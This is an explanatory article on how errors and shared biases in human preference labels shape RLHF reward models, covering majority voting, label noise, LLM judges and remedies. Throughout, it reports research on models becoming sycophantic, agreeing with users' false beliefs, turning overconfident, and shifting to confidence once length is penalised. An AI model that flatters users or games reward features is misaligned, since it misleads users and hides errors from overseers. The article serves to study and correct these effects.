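An answer can please a user without complimenting them, by endorsing their mistaken belief. Suppose the camper had written, "Salt will fix the boiling point, won't it?" A rater might then prefer answer B for either of two reasons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes raters who reward an answer for supporting the user's belief without sharing it from raters who reward it because they share the belief.

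Having someone other than the user label the answers weakens the effect of shared belief, because the new rater may know the belief is wrong. It doesn't help when most people hold the belief, such as the idea that low-fat food is good for a sick person. It also wouldn't stop a rater from preferring an answer that spares the user's feelings.

The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset in terms of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. The paper then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects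 were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception and two answers. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user and was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each of the 266 pairs, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

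These crowdworkers were judging someone else's belief, so they had no stake in it, although some may have shared it. Many were probably persuaded, like the raters misled by the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Sharma and colleagues suggest, partly on the basis of this experiment, that combining more people's preferences could reduce the problem. That would work for misconceptions that most raters can recognize, but a majority might be wrong about the hardest ones.

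Later analyses have found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, draw an important distinction based on whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment agreed with the user. In a separate check of 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority's 92% of the time.

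The two answers in a pair often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Part of this preference is justified, because many of the users were right. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

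Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was −2.3 points, so raters, if anything, preferred the answer that disagreed. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

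Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may be defending their own beliefs. This can't be the whole explanation, because raters for Community Alignment also wrote their own prompts. The two projects also differed in their raters, topics and the models that supplied the answers. In Community Alignment, the two answers agreed with the user equally in 70% of pairs, so most pairs gave raters no chance to choose the more agreeable answer.

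Across the datasets, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. This fits the idea that some raters reward answers that give users what they want, whatever the raters themselves believe. But the comparison doesn't rule out that users who are certain are also right more often.

Raters also reward sympathy, which doesn't always mean agreeing with the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets, about two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Comforting someone who asks for advice isn't an error in itself, so the instructions would have to say when an answer should be blunt.

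None of these analyses estimates how much raters within one project differ in their preference for responses that agree with the user. Community Alignment identifies its raters, so someone could repeat the length test using the grader's scores instead of word counts. The analysis should treat valid and invalid claims separately, because a rater who favors agreement only when the user is right has no bias to remove.

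### Shared biases and differences between raters

The table covers the biases that have some evidence from people or from models trained on their labels. "Error" means a departure from the factual standard or, on matters of style, from the developer's instructions.

| Bias | Evidence that raters share it | Evidence that raters differ | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for longer answers | People preferred detailed answers to concise ones, but not padded ones | Nobody seems to have published an estimate for length | Only if it leads to a wrong answer or breaks the instructions |
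| Trust in a confident tone | Combined labels missed more errors in confident outputs (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) | Not reported | Yes, when it hides a false claim |
| Penalty for expressed doubt | Indirect: all five reward models showed it (Fein and colleagues) | Not tested on raters in that study | Yes, if a confident wrong answer beats a hedged right one |
| Preference for lists | Majorities chose the structured version in about 90% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | An estimated 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs | Usually a matter of taste |
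| Dislike of jargon | Majorities chose the plainer version in 79% of pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Not measured for individual raters | Usually a matter of taste |
| Preference for flattery | None on average: majorities split about evenly (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Possible: the split fits either divided tastes or indifference | A matter of taste, unless the instructions forbid flattery |
| Preference for agreement with the user | A modest lean in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Almost no lean in Community Alignment, but nobody has compared individual raters | Yes, when the user's claim is false |

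## Which errors survive averaging and training

Rater errors can average out at two points. Before training, the developer can have several raters judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. During training, the reward model averages over thousands of similar pairs. Either step can remove most individual errors but not a shared bias, which training can enlarge.

### Majority voting

Suppose each of five raters is right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

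10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. In the dataset where a fifth of the pairs resemble the pasta question, each rater is wrong on 80% of those misleading pairs. The majority is still right on 94.2% of the ordinary pairs but on only 5.8% of the misleading ones, so it is right on 76.5% overall (0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058).

| Raters per pair | Majority right, no misleading pairs | Majority right, one fifth misleading |
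|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 78.8% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | just under 80% |

Adding raters makes the labels on misleading pairs worse. A single rater gets 20% of these pairs right, a majority of five gets 6%, and a majority of nine gets 2%. Overall accuracy rises only because voting improves the labels on ordinary pairs, and can never exceed 80%. Agreement rates can't be used to detect this problem, because they are 68% on both misleading and ordinary pairs.

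### The effective number of raters

When raters' errors are correlated, each extra rater adds less information. A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. Five raters count as five if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. In the example with misleading pairs, ρ is about 0.265, so five raters count as 2.4. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand raters would count as fewer than four here.

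Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that ρ has not been measured for real preference data, and that even a low value matters when many raters work under the same conditions. In their invented example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they count as only about 48 independent raters.

The effective number describes how precisely the labels measure the raters' average judgement, not whether that judgement is right. For example, suppose raters are always right on 36% of pairs and each toss a coin on the rest. As in the example with misleading pairs, each rater is right 68% of the time and ρ is 0.265. But a majority of five is right on only 68% of pairs, compared with 76.5% in that example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

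Correlated errors also affect comparisons between models. Hossain and colleagues had ten LLM judges vote on sets of 100 pairs and tested whether the votes significantly favoured one side. On the worst-affected type of question, 28% of the sets gave a result that was significant when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it treated each pair as a single observation. On mathematics questions this happened in at most 2% of sets. An auditor who compares two models should therefore treat each pair, rather than each vote, as one observation.

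### When each pair has only one label

Developers usually collect one label per pair, so they can't take a majority vote. Wu observes that the standard pipeline assumes one label is enough. Any averaging then happens inside the reward model, which has to give similar scores to similar answers. If one rater misclicks on a pair about boiling pasta, correct labels on other cooking questions counteract the error.

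In theory, this works well for random errors. If a share s of the labels is swapped at random, an answer that raters would have chosen with probability p now wins with probability

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With 20% of labels swapped, a preference of 73% shrinks to 64%, and the gap between the two scores falls from 1 to 0.57. The better answer still wins more often than not, as it does whenever fewer than half the labels are swapped. With enough data, the reward model would still rank the answers correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

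Wu tested this on HH-RLHF by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of its 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Wu measured signal by the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

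The smaller model's accuracy on the test labels fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink, as the formula predicts. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss a large amount of random error.

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the two models also differed in design and training settings, so the experiment can't show that size made the difference. If a reward model fitted the label probabilities exactly, swapping a quarter of the labels would at least halve every gap. The larger model's figure of 32.6% therefore probably reflects an imperfect fit rather than an ability to recognize wrong labels.

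### Is random error harmless?

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect on training as changing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If random errors halved every margin, the developer could compensate by halving the penalty. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen and others in which reward models seemed robust to random swaps below 30–40%. The small losses of accuracy in Wu's own experiment fit that result.

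Wu's other tests give more reason for concern. In one, a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. This test depends only on the ranking, not on the size of the gaps. The benefit of picking the top answer shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and vanished at 50%. It had to vanish there because the labels contain no information at that rate, so the decline at lower rates is more informative. However, Wu judged the chosen answers with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, which favours models that resemble it. The scores that the corrupted reward models gave their chosen answers kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

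Random errors can also make a reward model more dependent on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of them swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50% it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation between length and reward reached 0.39. Wu's summary compares the 0.16 with the 0.39, although they are different measures. The swaps didn't favour long answers, so they can't have taught the model to prefer them. More likely, they weakened what the model learned about quality, which gave an existing tendency to follow length more influence over the reward. If a reward model favours long answers, an auditor therefore can't assume that the raters did too.

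The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (close pairs). Swaps on clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while swaps on close pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, swaps on close pairs changed which answer scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for swaps on clear pairs.

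This result is surprising, because a wrong label changes the scores most when the model is confident of the opposite. Wu's test is also harsher than ordinary carelessness, since it reversed the label on every close pair, whereas raters who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time. Reversing every label is closer to a shared bias that decides all the close pairs. The result therefore supports the view that systematic errors on close pairs are dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about slips.

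Random error is much less harmful than a shared bias of the same size, but it increases the amount of data the reward model needs to learn the same preferences. If the data run short, the model can rely on surface features such as length instead. The labels in HH-RLHF also contained errors before Wu swapped any. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10–15% from the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, though that level of agreement is also compatible with an error rate of about 25%.

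### How training enlarges a shared bias

Random errors shrink the gaps between scores, while a shared bias adds a gap between answers that should score the same. In an invented example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, two answers are equally good, so raters should choose each 50% of the time, but a shared bias leads them to choose one 53% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the favoured answer higher by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12 points.

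RLHF then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, a lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

exp(Δr / λ)

If λ is 1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will give the favoured one 53% of the time after it, matching the raters. If λ is 0.1, the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of 3.3 and the model will give it 77% of the time, so training amplifies the raters' lean from three percentage points to 27.

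The formula enlarges good preferences in the same way, which is why this kind of training works. If one answer is better by half a point, a bias of 0.12 towards the other won't change which one the model prefers. The bias does the most damage when the answers are otherwise about equally good, or when raters can't see the better answer's advantage. In the pasta example, four of the five labels don't count against the false claim, so training would reinforce both the length and the claim.

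Length is the usual example of this growth. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Singhal and others and by Park and others, in which preference training produced wordier models, both with a separate reward model and with direct training on the preferred answers. These studies are now dated, and wordier answers don't prove that a small bias among raters grew. Raters may have had good reason to prefer detail, or the reward model may have added a bias of its own, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models did. To measure growth directly, a developer would have to estimate the weight on length separately in the raters' labels, the reward model and the trained model's answers.

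### What happens when a developer corrects one bias

The obvious response to a bias is to subtract it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues did this for length in the experiment that produced an overconfident model. They trained a small version of Llama four times each with no length penalty, a medium penalty, and a full penalty of 8 reward points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). As the penalty rose, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

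Reward bias substitution occurs when a model that can no longer gain reward from one feature, such as length, gains it from another, such as confidence. This can happen because such features tend to occur together. A penalty on length discourages expressions of doubt, which take up words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. However, the experiment used one small model and one reward model, and confidence rose much less than accuracy fell. The penalty may also have hurt accuracy more simply, by leaving the model less room to work out its answers.

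Length may also be related to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A penalty on length could therefore encourage a model to side with the user, although they found no significant change in this behaviour in the training experiment.

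A developer can't detect substitution by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same scores on such a set can result from a successful correction, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. The outcome also depends on which answers the language model starts to produce after training on the corrected reward. The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it worked. One popular method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models it was applied to ended up preferring shorter ones.

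They advise trying the corrected reward on at least two language models and measuring the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers as well as their correctness. The same precaution makes sense when a developer corrects the labels instead of the reward, for example by telling raters to ignore length, because raters who can't check the content might then rely more on tone.

### Which errors each remedy can reach

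The voting example gives a rough comparison of the main remedies. The expert in this table is right on 90% of pairs of each kind.

| Remedy | Labels right, no misleading pairs | Labels right, one fifth misleading |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 80% | 68% |
| Majority of five raters | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Only pairs on which all five agree (33% of pairs) | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| One expert per pair | 90% | 90% |
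| Majority of five, but one expert on misleading pairs | 94.2% | 93.4% |

Five ordinary raters do better than one expert when their errors are independent, but worse when they share a bias. When they do share a bias, it is best to send only the misleading pairs to experts, but the developer has to find those pairs first. Even then, experts help only with biases that come from ignorance. A dietitian will recognize bad advice about pancreatic cancer, but may like lists or a confident tone as much as anyone.

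Keeping only unanimous pairs works very well against individual errors. When raters share a bias, it discards two-thirds of the data and still leaves a fifth of the labels wrong. It also removes the close pairs, where the reward model may have most to learn. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found that training only on examples with high agreement brought no meaningful improvement, though their experiment used simulated robots, not language models.

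The table doesn't cover dropping or weighting raters, because every rater in the example is equally reliable. These remedies help when some raters are much worse than others. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates without reference labels how often each rater confuses one label with another. It needs several labels per item, so it can't be used on most preference data.

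Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, offer a method that needs only one label per item and a code for each rater. It gives rater i a weight β_i between 0 and 1, and assumes that

P(rater i gives label y) = β_i P(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

where P(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to label y, and K is the number of possible labels. A rater with a weight of 1 follows the model's prediction, and one with a weight of 0 guesses. Training estimates the weights and the model together, so labels from raters who seem to guess count for less.

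Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on text classification, not on preferences. In one test, 300 crowdworkers had judged whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks. With one label per comment, a mid-sized model reached 84.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 92.4% with REALM. With all the labels for each comment, accuracy was 84.9% with majority voting, 91.6% with Dawid and Skene's method and 93.5% with REALM. Most developers should expect smaller gains, because the researchers had picked the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. On a dataset from trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

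Ghiasvand and colleagues found that the weights are hard to estimate when there are only two labels, as is usual in preference data. On one set of two-choice questions, a simulated rater who was right 90% of the time received a weight of only 0.28. The method still ranked the raters correctly, so the weights can show which raters to check, but not how accurate each rater is.

Weighting also does not correct a shared bias. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested errors that followed a regular pattern, but the pattern was different for each unreliable rater. If most raters make the same mistake, weighting methods such as Shejole and colleagues' will reduce the influence of those who avoid it. Removing inconsistent raters carries a similar risk. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that removing them changes some majority labels, but did not show that the new labels are better.

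### LLM judges as a second check

LLM judges are cheap, so a developer might have several of them check the raters' labels, but the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues studied ten judges, which were five small open models each used with two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

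Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were more alike. Although GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On general test pairs, they were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. On safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average of 71%. Strong judges shared fewer errors with weak judges than with each other, and adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

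Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same on a task with labels such as "contradiction". The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

These figures describe how LLM judges resemble one another, not whether they share the raters' biases. There is some reason to suspect that they do, since the judges in Jha's study agreed with crowdworkers slightly more often than with experts. An LLM judge is most useful for finding pairs for a person to check. When it disagrees with a rater, probably at least one of them has made a mistake or the pair is a matter of taste, but even when they agree, the same feature of a response may have misled both.

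### Why agreement between biased checkers confirms nothing

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, explain the problem with an example much like the pasta question. A rater chooses the longer of two answers, although it is wrong. The developer asks a second and then a third person or model whether the label is right, and both approve it because they also favour long answers. If the developer treats the approvals as independent evidence, the developer becomes more confident in a wrong label with each one.

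In the voting example, raters are right on 68% of pairs, and a fifth of the pairs are misleading. A developer who knows this but assumes that errors are independent will calculate a 91% chance that a label is right after two further raters approve it, and a 99.97% chance after ten do. The true chances are 79% and 80%. Nearly all the wrong labels that survive are on misleading pairs, where similar raters will approve them again.

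Yang and colleagues prove that if a bias pulls checkers towards a wrong label more strongly than the evidence pulls them away from it, someone who ignores the bias and keeps asking will become certain that the wrong label is right. If checkers approve right and wrong labels equally often, their approval carries no information, however many of them there are. LLM judges came close to this on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of human preferences, where later judgements supported the first label 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong.

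A useful check has to draw on information the biased checkers didn't have. Yang and colleagues had language models verify 40 factual claims after reading background notes, some of which were misleading. One false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The first label was correct, but two models supported the claim after reading notes that gave the date as 22 September. A third model, which looked up evidence without seeing the notes, restored the correct label.

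A method called JABER estimates the chance that a label is right and the chance that a shared bias is at work, then uses both to decide whether to accept the label, check it again or call in an independent judge. In a test on 40 claims it made no errors, while a version that ignored shared bias made one. A simple rule also made no errors. It obtained a new label and called in the independent judge whenever the new label differed from the old one. JABER cost less than that rule in the main test, though its savings over other methods depended on the penalties the researchers set for mistakes and unresolved cases. Because the test used only 40 claims and a bias that the researchers had introduced themselves, it is better evidence for independent checks than for JABER's way of scheduling them.

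### From symptom to remedy

1. Draw about 200 random pairs, obtain reference labels for them, and have five raters judge each pair. Compare the accuracy of single raters with that of the majority.
2. If the majority is right on nearly all the pairs, the errors are mostly individual. When a few raters make most of them, retrain, drop or down-weight those raters. When the errors are spread evenly, collect more labels, either on the same pairs or on new ones.
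3. If the majority is often wrong, read the pairs it got wrong and look for what the winning answers have in common. Send the pairs to experts if the mistakes take special knowledge to see. Allow more time or shorter shifts if the mistakes increase under a tight limit or late in the day. Rewrite the instructions and have the pairs relabelled if most raters misread them in the same way.
4. If the wrong answers that won are mainly longer, tidier or more confident, ask raters to judge accuracy separately, and get the facts from a source that doesn't depend on their impression. Test the suspected bias with pairs that differ only in that feature.
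5. If there can be no reference label because the pairs concern taste or values, ask the same raters again. Raters who contradict themselves need clearer pairs or more attention. Raters who repeat their choices but disagree with one another have different preferences, so keep their separate labels and decide which preferences the model should follow.
6. After any correction, train a model on the new labels or reward and measure its answers for length, confidence, flattery and accuracy. If one improves and another gets worse, return to step 3 with the new answers.
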